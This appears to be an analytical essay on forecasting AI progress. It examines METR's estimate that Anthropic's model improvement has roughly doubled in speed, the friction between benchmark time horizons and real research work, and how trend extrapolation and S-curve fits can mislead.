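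The 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 is based on scores on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, and has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Part of it comes from models that outsiders can't use. Anthropic's earlier estimate was about 1.7, and it rose when the newest internal models were added. Drawing on this and other evidence, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

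METR had not expected progress to speed up. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of the report's opening, includes METR's reasoning that research has diminishing returns and depends on compute, so a marked acceleration would probably require some other input to grow remarkably fast. Since METR has ruled out faster growth in training compute, AI labour is an obvious candidate.

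METR's best guess is that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, according to the podcast transcript *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* by Luisa Rodriguez. If so, progress without the added help would be about 1.18 times the old rate, and the help makes it 1.6 times faster than that. The present speed-up in the ratio rule would then be at least 1.6, and higher if AI was already helping noticeably before October 2025.

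The public evidence for the 80% is thin. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. With Greenblatt's exponents, a true twelvefold labour speed-up would make overall progress about three times as fast, well above the measured 1.9 times. Either the employees overestimate the gain or labour matters less than those exponents imply.

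METR found no sign that algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute would seriously limit progress over the next 12 months. However, it has changed its view of these bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and it is not confident in its current view.

Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say only that material had been removed and that its conclusions depended on it. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but defended the redactions, arguing that explaining what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster.

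McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. The company has since addressed part of the question in its filing to go public. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two years of progress in one year, and in August the company reported a speed-up below that. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the company's private figures. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic now places itself over the threshold in the filing, based on its overall pace and on what it expects from future models. This is a judgement about where the company is heading, so it adds little evidence about what caused the speed-up so far.

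### How much depends on the break date

Anthropic had already found a steeper trend in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to the forum post *Over eight months of progress in two*, the company tried two dates for the start of the steeper trend.

| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
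| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The earlier slope is almost the same in both rows, but the later slope more than doubles. A break in February leaves only two months of data for the new line, so Mythos Preview's score largely determines its slope. The post's scores, about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview, are estimates from Anthropic's graph. At the old rate, that eight-point gain would have taken about six months. Extending the steeper line for a year would predict a gain of 67 points, based largely on that one result.

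Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which scored close to the old trend. This fits a one-off jump but doesn't rule out a lasting acceleration, because Opus 4.7 was a smaller model and Mythos Preview probably arrived too late to help much with developing it.

Epoch AI's public scores allow a similar test of the October 2025 break. The table compares how fast Anthropic's scores grew before and after Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released at the end of September 2025. Each rate is based on only two models.

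| Starting model for the old rate | Old rate | Ratio, if the new rate ends at Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Ratio, if it ends at Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 12.9 points a year | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 8.6 points a year | 2.6 | 2.1 |

The starting model matters because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, scored 7.5 points above the company's best model from four months earlier. The old rate includes that jump if the measurement starts in 2024, but not if it starts in February 2025. The end point matters because Opus 5 came out six weeks after Fable 5 and scored slightly lower. Each score is also uncertain by about three points either way, which widens the range further.

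METR used more models and benchmarks than this rough check did. It also repeated its analysis with different statistical methods and without certain models, and almost every version showed progress speeding up by a factor of around two. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the finding on public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. The acceleration is therefore probably real, but its size is much less certain than the single figure of 1.9 suggests.

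### Was it one very large model?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Allowing for the jump lowers Anthropic's speed-up to about 1.4.

Public scores give some support to this. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 157.7 in late May 2026, and Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, scored 162.5 12 days later. Research can't have advanced by nearly five points in that time, so most of the gap must come from differences between the two models, probably including size. Without those five points, Anthropic's new rate up to Fable 5 falls from 22 points a year to 16, and its ratio to the rate since Claude 3 Opus falls from 1.7 to 1.2.

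METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully answer the question, because a company's training compute can grow steadily while its released models get larger in steps. Suppose compute quadruples every year, but the company releases models of roughly the same size for a year and then one that uses all the extra compute. Scores rise steeply when the large model arrives, although compute growth has not sped up. A trend line that starts shortly before that release will be too steep.

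Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris's reply fairly describes what METR believes, but outsiders can't use evidence they haven't seen to choose between 1.4 and 1.9.

### Was Anthropic catching up?

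Another possibility is that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, with OpenAI getting most of the benefit of reasoning and large-scale reinforcement learning from late 2024 and Anthropic getting it a year later. The size of the speedup is about right, since Epoch AI's rate for reasoning models is 2.3 times its rate for other models.

OpenAI's scores fit this fairly well. Its best score rose by about 13 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and then by about 15 points a year up to July 2026, so there was no clear second break. But the later rate is 21 points a year if that period ends with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026.

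Anthropic's scores fit this explanation less well because its jump from reasoning came in February 2025, only five months after OpenAI's and well before the break that METR found. The explanation works only if the later gain came from expanding reinforcement learning, not from introducing reasoning. This can't be tested with public data because Anthropic doesn't publish how much compute it uses for reinforcement learning.

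There is better evidence that Anthropic was behind and caught up. When Sonnet 4.5 came out, it was three points below GPT-5. By June 2026, Fable 5 was almost one point above OpenAI's best. Closing and reversing that gap accounts for about a quarter of Anthropic's gain over the period. In the spring, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* similarly noted that outsiders who converted Mythos Preview's score to Epoch AI's scale placed it roughly on the industry-wide trend, even though it was well above Anthropic's own.

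METR accepts that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when Anthropic is compared with other companies. It suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its earlier models less closely to the tests. In either case, the recent gains would still be real, but the old rate would be too low a baseline for a forecast.

### How much is due to AI and how much to experiment compute?

Experiment compute is a separate input from training compute. If it grew unusually fast, AI's share of the speed-up would be smaller. By Greenblatt's formula, if training compute contributes as much as before, algorithmic progress has to be 2.35 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast. The table shows combinations that would produce this speed-up, with shares measured on a logarithmic scale.

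| AI's share of the speed-up in algorithmic progress | Labour speed-up since October 2025 | Experiment compute, compared with its old trend |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.7 times | on trend |
| 80% | 3.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Half | 2.2 times | 2.6 times |

The last column counts only growth above the old trend, because the old rate of progress already includes the effect of the usual growth.

AI's share is under half if AI has sped up labour by a factor of less than about 2.2 since October 2025. Kwa's central estimate for mid-2026 was 2.5, which would put AI's share at about 60%. Greenblatt's estimate from the spring was about 1.6, which would put it at 30%. Both estimates predate the newest internal models, so the share may have risen since.

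Experiment compute probably grew faster than its old trend, but perhaps not by enough to explain half of the speedup. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year, and a dollar buys about 49% more compute each year, which implies that its compute has been growing about sixfold a year. That is 1.5 times OpenAI's fourfold growth, which matches the 80% row. This comparison is only suggestive, because the spending includes compute for customers and Anthropic's earlier growth rate may not have been fourfold.

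The timing also suggests that AI's share has grown. The models that Anthropic released in late 2025 took months to develop, so their developers had only older, weaker models to help them. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the advances it could identify behind Mythos Preview to human research, and concluded that AI had not helped significantly. Todd reached the same view because a labour speed-up of 1.6 would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. METR agrees that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

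Since then, AI has taken on much more of the work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads under human supervision rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. So something else may have started the acceleration, and AI may now be sustaining it. If so, AI's current share is higher than its average share since October 2025, and a forecaster who uses the ratio rule needs the current share.

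### What the index may miss

All of these estimates concern tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that progress on messier tasks may not have sped up as much. If developers increasingly train on gradable tasks, the index will rise faster than general ability.

The index can also miss progress. METR notes that AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks have not started rising much faster, even as models have begun to solve famous open problems. Some growth rates in the internal data have also risen further in recent months, so a straight line fitted to the whole period since October 2025 may understate the latest growth.

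### What each explanation predicts

These explanations lead to very different forecasts for the next year. The table applies each explanation to Anthropic's index, using the old rate of 15.5 points a year.

| Explanation | What happens to the slope | Gain over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| One large model caused the whole break | It returns to the old rate | about 16 points |
| One large model caused part of it, as Ord argues | It stays at 1.4 times the old rate | about 22 points |
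| The recent causes continue at the same strength | It stays at 1.9 times the old rate | about 29 points |
| AI's help keeps growing, and the speed-up doubles again within a year | It keeps getting steeper | about 42 points |

If Anthropic was mainly catching up, its growth should fall back towards the industry's rate now that it is level with OpenAI. A late gain from reinforcement learning would last longer, but would fade once that training took up a large share of compute. Extra experiment compute would sustain the faster pace only while that compute kept growing faster than its old trend.

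The research equation implies that AI's help keeps the line steeper only if that help keeps growing. The line could also steepen without more help from AI if each doubling of task length gets easier, which Todd doesn't rule out.

A few months of new scores won't be enough to tell these cases apart. After three months, the scores projected from the old and current rates differ by only 3.5 points, about as much as the uncertainty in a single model's score on Epoch AI's index. After a year they differ by 14 points, which would be hard to miss. Comparing models of similar size would give a clearer answer sooner, because it would remove most of the effect of occasional very large training runs.

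## Does a benchmark trend include the friction of real work?

METR's time horizons come from test tasks, which lack much of the friction of real work, such as unclear goals, other people, scarce resources, mistakes with serious consequences and results that no program can score. The trend reflects how hard the tasks are but little of this friction. A forecaster who wants to predict when AI can do real jobs therefore has to adjust the time horizons downward for friction, and this isn't double counting. The size of the adjustment depends on whether friction grows as tasks get longer.

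### What the test tasks leave out

Kwa and colleagues listed five differences between their tasks and real ones, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. A computer program can score every task, so the goal has to be precise and leaves little room for judgement. The models never work with or compete against anyone else. Few tasks require them to ration a limited resource, and few penalize a single mistake. The test environment usually stays the same unless the model changes it.

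The human times also differ from those in a real workplace, because METR timed skilled people who were new to each task. It notes that experts who already know a project would probably finish sooner. A two-hour horizon therefore means about two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

To see how much the differences from real work matter, Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks of a minute or longer on 16 signs of messiness. No model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result. Those models are now old, and the trend matters more for a forecast. Success rates rose at similar speeds on the messier and cleaner halves. But a program could grade even the messier tasks, so this is weak evidence about work that no program can grade.

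Kinniment and colleagues have since tested models on tasks that need more judgement. Models are improving on these too, but from a low level. One task was to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

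*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes a test closer to real research. A team gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had dropped promising ideas after trying them on poor data, stuck to weak directions after their own reviews found problems, and left more than half of their budget for running AI models unspent. The test covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Still, METR's main tasks hardly test the skills the agents lacked.

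### A constant penalty or a growing one

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, calls the cost of friction a "messiness tax". Barak suggests that it may simply multiply the time horizon by a constant c, which is less than one:

real horizon = c × benchmark horizon

Like constant waste, a constant penalty lowers the line without changing its slope. Real work then reaches each milestone later than the benchmark does, by

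delay = log₂(1/c) × doubling time

If friction divides the horizon by ten, real work is 3.3 doublings behind the benchmark. That is a delay of 12 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or 23 months at the older doubling time of seven months.

Barak is confident that friction lowers the line a good deal, but leaves open whether it changes the slope. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a reason to expect friction to have a larger effect as tasks get longer. Over weeks or months, goals change, the work depends on other people, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. These problems matter less in a task that takes an afternoon.

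Suppose there is no penalty at one hour, and the penalty doubles whenever the benchmark horizon quadruples. The real horizon is then the square root of the benchmark horizon, with both measured in hours. The table starts from a benchmark horizon of 16 hours that doubles every 3.6 months.

| Months from now | Benchmark horizon | Real horizon, constant tenfold penalty | Real horizon, growing penalty |
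|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 1.6 hours | 4 hours |
| 14.4 | 256 hours | 26 hours | 16 hours |
| 28.8 | 4,096 hours | 410 hours | 64 hours |

The growing penalty is milder at first, but it halves the slope, so the real horizon doubles only every 7.2 months. A forecaster can't distinguish the two cases from a single measurement of the gap between benchmark and real work, and needs to know how the gap changes over time.

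### OpenAI's internal tasks

The most detailed public evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026). OpenAI estimated how often coding agents finished its researchers' tasks without human intervention. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours, from 13% to 35%.

METR's S-shaped curve can turn these rates into rough time horizons. The horizons in the table come from placing each range at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing the curve through the two points for each month.

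| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5.0 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 35% success, the time horizon grew almost as fast as METR's trend. At 50% it grew more slowly, and at 80% it barely grew. The 80% result is the least reliable because it extends the curve far below the shortest tasks used to fit it.

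In October, the 50% horizon on real research tasks at OpenAI was about a twelfth of the 27 hours that the best public models reach on METR's tasks. If that ratio is constant, the horizon on real tasks is about 13 months behind the benchmark.

Friction could explain the slow growth at 80%. If 15% of requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as an ambiguous instruction or a broken tool, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 25% fail this way, no agent can reach 80% at any task length. METR's tasks are well specified, so this problem affects them much less.

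EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that the figures don't isolate changes in capability, because researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. This is a serious weakness in the data. If people hand over harder tasks as agents improve, success rates understate the progress. This probably happened to some extent, because OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* report, from September, found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks.

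The September report also found that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The November success rates exclude tasks that needed such help, so they leave out a lot of useful work that agents do with some steering.

Success also varies greatly with the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI and from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, most of them covering August to October.

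| Kind of work | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

The lowest rate is for a kind of programming, so real work can involve a lot of friction even in the field that METR's tasks mainly cover. Because the rates differ, one constant can't describe every kind of work. As agents take over the easier kinds, researchers will spend more of their time on the rest, and the average penalty on the remaining work may rise.

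### Is the gap widening?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that benchmark forecasts are badly misleading about real work and are getting worse. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after correcting for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and tool errors, and about nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. If the penalty stayed constant, gaps of that size would mean a delay of about a year and a half.

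Part of the gap depends on whose working time is used to measure a task. According to Naam, METR estimated that an expert in a task's field could be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled people it timed. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates assume an expert, this difference accounts for up to a factor of ten. Removing the full factor of ten would leave gaps of about threefold and fourfold, equivalent to a delay of six or seven months.

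Naam also reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. The estimates from OpenAI's March and October figures also suggest slower growth than predicted. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's own capabilities index has been rising by 16.4 points a year. By Naam's rule of thumb of five points per doubling, the 80% horizon should have doubled about every 3.7 months, compared with 19 months in the table.

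A widening gap is plausible, because reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can check, and METR's tasks are of that kind.

Naam's case is strongest for work that needs high reliability. At lower success rates the gap has widened much less, and the shift towards harder tasks may explain some or all of the widening. The penalty could be constant or growing moderately.

The choice matters for long forecasts. METR's trend reaches a horizon of one working month by about September 2027. The horizon on OpenAI's real tasks, starting from 2.2 hours in October 2026, would reach one working month by about September 2028 if it doubles every 3.6 months, or around May 2029 if it keeps doubling every five.

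A forecaster can still count friction twice. One way is to allow for friction by requiring a very long benchmark horizon before treating a job as automated, and then to lower the trend line for the same reason. Another is to subtract a friction penalty from OpenAI's internal success rates, which already include friction.

The slope of METR's trend already reflects the usual friction in AI companies' own research. A forecaster should therefore account for friction when converting a benchmark score into an ability to do real work, but should not also lower the projected rate at which models improve.

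### After the code is written

Even when an AI system completes a programming task, people may still have to review the code, combine it with their own and release it. METR found that agents did substantially worse when METR scored their work as a whole instead of with an automatic test. TechRadar reports that work at OpenAI that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

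OpenAI's September report found that researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less. Before an improvement reaches a finished model, researchers must also test it at scale, catch the bugs and add it to the main training run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the rest.

If AI writes more and more code but people can't review and test it any faster, a rising share of the code will sit waiting. That penalty would grow even if the quality of the code stays the same.

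### What programmers report

Asking people how much AI helps them can be an unreliable way to measure its effect with friction included. In METR's controlled trial in early 2025, sixteen experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects and were allowed to use AI on randomly chosen tasks. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

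METR ran another trial in late 2025. The result suggested a speed-up but was too uncertain to rule out no effect, partly because developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR expects such trials to become more expensive, because the extra effort of working without AI keeps growing.

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. At the median, they reported that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figure because people also use AI for extra tasks of little value.

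Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR also examined seven people who had reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. In the two cases where it could inspect public results, it was confident that they had overstated the gain.

OpenAI's researchers were asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of the team's headcount. If the remaining 60% with agents could do as much as the full team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate falls within METR's range, but it also relies on a hypothetical answer that nobody has tested.

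Respondents to METR's survey thought that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, around the time the trial found that it slowed developers down. They put the factor at 2 in March 2026 and expected 2.5 a year later. The respondents and the developers in the trial did different work, so both results could be right. But if the 2025 figure was too high and the 2026 figure is accurate, AI's help has grown faster than the respondents think. If both figures are too high by the same proportion, the respondents overestimate how much AI helps, but their estimate of its growth is about right.

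## Is it double counting to subtract known bottlenecks from the trend?

A measured trend already reflects the obstacles that slowed past progress, so lowering it for a coming obstacle, such as a shortage of training text, is double counting unless obstacles will slow progress more than they did before. Suppose time horizons would double four times a year without obstacles, and new obstacles remove one doubling every year. The measured trend is then three doublings a year. If next year's obstacles also remove one doubling, a forecaster who subtracts it from the trend gets two and has counted those obstacles twice. If they will remove two doublings, the right forecast is two, because the trend already accounts for one of them.

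### Why lists of obstacles lead to low forecasts

Obstacles are usually easier to see than the ways around them, because people can identify a shortage of chips or text before anyone has invented a method to overcome it. A forecast that subtracts every visible obstacle but adds nothing for unknown solutions therefore tends to be too low.

In mid-2024, for example, sceptics argued that developers had nearly run out of good training text, and that scaling might have a couple of orders of magnitude left or none. Their concern about the text was reasonable, but the first reasoning models arrived within months, and measured progress sped up.

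Defenders of extrapolation see a general pattern in cases like this, in which one source of progress runs out, much as the critics predicted, and another that nobody had listed takes over. The seemingly smooth exponential is then made up of successive S-curves, each of which rises quickly and levels off. On this view, a forecaster should give real weight to the trend continuing, even without knowing what will drive it.

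The weak point is the timing, because a new S-curve may not start just as the old one flattens, and the gap could last for years. AI research went through two "winters", roughly 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2000, when funding and interest collapsed. But the winters barely show up on a chart of how well computers played chess, so whether they count as gaps in progress depends on how you measure it.

### How long should an unexplained trend last?

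The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026) suggests that forecasters who don't understand what drives a trend should, by default, expect it to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. This rule is often called Lindy's law.

The rule follows from a simple probability model. Suppose you come across a trend at a random moment in its life. There is a 50% chance that you are in the first half, in which case the time left is longer than the time that has passed. More generally, if the trend is a years old,

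chance that it lasts at least another r years = a / (a + r)

The post illustrates this with geysers. If a sign says a geyser last erupted 10 minutes ago, the formula gives an 86% chance of an eruption within the next hour. If the last eruption was 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 900 million.

Counted from 2019, the AI trend was seven years old in 2026, so the chance that it ends within another two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The post says that the trend should last another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median. The mean is infinite because the formula gives too much probability to extremely long durations.

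The answer depends heavily on what counts as the trend. The table shows the position in May 2026.

| Trend | Age | Chance of two more years | Chance of seven more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research since 1956 | 70 years | 97% | 91% |
| Growth in time horizons since 2019 | 7 years | 78% | 50% |
| Faster growth in time horizons since late 2024 | 1.5 years | 43% | 18% |

Astral Codex Ten recommends measuring from the last time the trend changed shape, so the bottom row applies. By that count, the slope was more likely than not to change within two years. But the last change was upwards, and the rule doesn't predict the direction of the next one.

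If a show runs for 100 days, the rule's forecast of the total is too short for the first 50 days and too long for the last 50. A median forecast should miss equally often in each direction, so it isn't a real flaw that the rule always fails on a show's last day, when it predicts that the run is only half over.

The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is a more serious problem. People start discussing a trend once it has become impressive, which may be late in its life. The model also assumes that the forecaster knows nothing about the trend's causes or how long such trends usually last. The post acknowledges this and says a forecast based on causes is better where one is available. It says people who expect AI progress to level off should either present such a forecast or explain why they reject the default.

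### What the curve leaves out

A trend can give some reason to expect more of the same even without a causal explanation. Farmer and Lafond's time trends forecast the costs of 53 technologies reasonably well without any account of their causes. Some critics argue that such trends give no reason to expect continuation, which is too strong, but they are right that outside knowledge can override a trend's forecast.

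Anthropic's annualized revenue grew about 300-fold in three years, from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in the spring of 2026. Another six years at that rate would take it to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times the current output of the world economy. The rule that a trend tends to last as long again as it already has gives those six years of growth a one-in-three chance. We know from the size of the world economy that there is a ceiling, even though the revenue figures alone show no sign of one.

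Knowing about causes can also raise a forecast. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but badly for tasks it can't do at all. When scores are near zero, there is no useful trend to extend. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do, and it didn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions, all prominent abilities by 2025.

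For such tasks, Erdil suggests starting from the resources that the human brain needs. Evolution found the brain's learning algorithm using far fewer than 10^45 search operations, and developers had so far used perhaps 10^30 at most. If the search is equally likely to succeed at any order of magnitude between those figures, using 1,000 times as many operations by 2030 would cover three of the 15 orders of magnitude, giving a 20% chance of finding an algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true chance is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more training compute.

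The result is only as reliable as the assumption of an even spread, which Erdil chose for lack of a better one. Still, the calculation uses information that no benchmark trend contains, and it suggests faster progress rather than another bottleneck.

Estimates of task difficulty can also change how a forecaster reads the trend. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated how hard each task is for AI instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises roughly as METR assumed elsewhere. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

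Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. But GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and the best models passed 30 minutes around the end of 2024, so some of the growth in between came easily. The doublings just after that were harder, which makes it less likely that easier doublings explain the recent speed-up, at least for task lengths that METR's tests cover well.

### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

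Exponential growth must level off eventually, but fitting an S-curve to the data rarely locates the ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that forecasts from S-curves tend to be poor unless the data run from before the inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, to after it. This is because data from the growth phase contain little information about what will eventually slow the growth.

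The formula for the usual S-curve makes the problem clear. If E is the value that a pure exponential would have reached and L is the ceiling, then

actual value = E / (1 + E/L)

Suppose time horizons have a ceiling of 100 hours. When the exponential trend is at one hour, the ceiling lowers the true value by only 1%. When the trend is at 27 hours, the true value is 21 hours. Measurement error easily hides that gap. Lee reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The time-horizon data therefore can neither rule out nor support a ceiling of 100 hours.

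A trend can also combine several S-curves. Suppose AI's overall ability is the product of five technologies, each of which improves it by 20% a year until that technology levels off. Ability grows 2.5-fold a year at first, 2.1-fold after one technology levels off and 1.7-fold after two. Growth stays exponential only if a new technology replaces each one that levels off. A long, straight trend is evidence that replacements have been arriving about as fast as they were needed. A forecaster who subtracts for the next technology to level off, but leaves out its likely replacement, is double counting because the trend already reflects earlier technologies levelling off.

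### Trends that lasted and trends that didn't

Official forecasters have a poor record of predicting when a trend will change. Astral Codex Ten describes how successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook* forecast that growth in new solar installations would level off, but installations kept growing. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would soon level off, but in many countries they kept falling.

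Moore's law also outlived many predictions of its end, although sustaining it took an ever larger research effort. But it is a less perfect example than it seems. According to *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express, Gordon Moore first saw the density of components doubling about every year and expected that to continue. In the version that lasted, density doubles about every two years. Over 40 years, the two rates differ by a factor of a million.

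Examples like these prove little by themselves, because people remember the trends that lasted. Suppose 100 trends each have a 50% chance of surviving any given decade. After five decades, about three are left. Someone who studies only those three might conclude that trends are very durable, even though each of them still has a 50% chance of ending in the next decade.

Many trends did end:

- The airspeed record rose for decades as jets replaced propellers and faster engines followed, but it has stood at about 3,500 km/h since 1976. Nobody has had enough reason to pay for something faster.
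- Chipmakers stopped raising clock speeds much in the 2000s, when further increases became too costly for the benefit. The number of transistors kept growing, so a forecaster's success depended on which measure of chips they had extended.
- World population was growing by about 2% a year in 1970. At that rate it would now be about 11 billion, but it is a little over 8 billion.
- Spain's economy grew steadily until 2008 and was barely larger ten years later.

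Population forecasting has evidence for both sides. Extending the fall in birth rates would have been more accurate than the official forecasts, but the same method would have given poor forecasts if applied to population growth.

A fairer test would choose trends without looking at how they turned out. The 62 technologies that Nagy and colleagues studied come closer to this, since they include many obscure chemicals as well as famous successes. In that sample, forecasts from simple time trends were nearly as accurate as forecasts based on production. But the sample still overrepresents technologies that survived, because each needed at least ten years of data to be included.

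### METR's 2025 projection

METR's own forecast is a more direct test. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected a one-month time horizon for late 2029. They expected compute limits to slow growth somewhat but didn't adjust the projection for this.

They also considered the faster trend of 2024 and early 2025, but with much less confidence because it rested on only six models. That trend implied a 50% chance of reaching a one-month horizon in 2027 or early 2028. The table extends both trends from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model they had tested, which had a horizon of 59 minutes. For the faster trend, it uses the 104-day doubling time they found for 2024 models.

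| | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend | 212 days | 8 hours |
| Trend of 2024 models | 104 days | 67 hours |
| Measured by Kinniment and colleagues | | up to 27 hours |

The measured value lies between the two trends' predictions, although METR's change of tasks makes the comparison rough. The long-run trend's prediction was too low by a factor of more than three, and subtracting something for compute limits would have increased the error. The recent trend's prediction was too high by a factor of about 2.5. A forecaster who leaves the trend alone therefore still has to choose which stretch of the past to extend.

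The result also applies only to the kind of task METR measures. Someone who had used the chart to forecast progress on the real work that Naam examines would have been too optimistic.

### The refit that found a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data supported a plateau at least as well as an exponential. They fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models and found that its inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

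An S-curve of this kind is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point. The best models in June 2025 had horizons of a little under two hours, so the fitted curve implied a ceiling of less than four hours, which measurements soon exceeded.

| Model | When METR added it | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
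| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | roughly 16 hours |

The paper's list of models stops just before Opus 4.5, although METR had published its estimate for that model about seven weeks before the paper appeared. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports the Mythos figure, which is at the edge of what METR's tasks could measure. Even so, all three estimates are above the implied ceiling.

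The fitting method helps explain the error. Ge and colleagues minimized the squared error in the horizons themselves, while METR uses their logarithms. On the raw scale, a curve that overestimates GPT-2's two-second horizon tenfold is wrong by only 18 seconds. A curve that misses a horizon of two and a half hours by 10% is wrong by 15 minutes, which counts 2,500 times as much once squared. The fit therefore depended almost entirely on a handful of recent models, and the years of exponential growth before them had little effect on it.

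The paper's main model multiplied an S-curve for the abilities of base models by a second S-curve for reasoning. The first curve had its inflection in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. The model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. On METR's long-run trend, the horizon in July 2026 would have been about five hours, less than half of what Opus 4.6 had reached in February, so the forecast was too low even before it levelled off.

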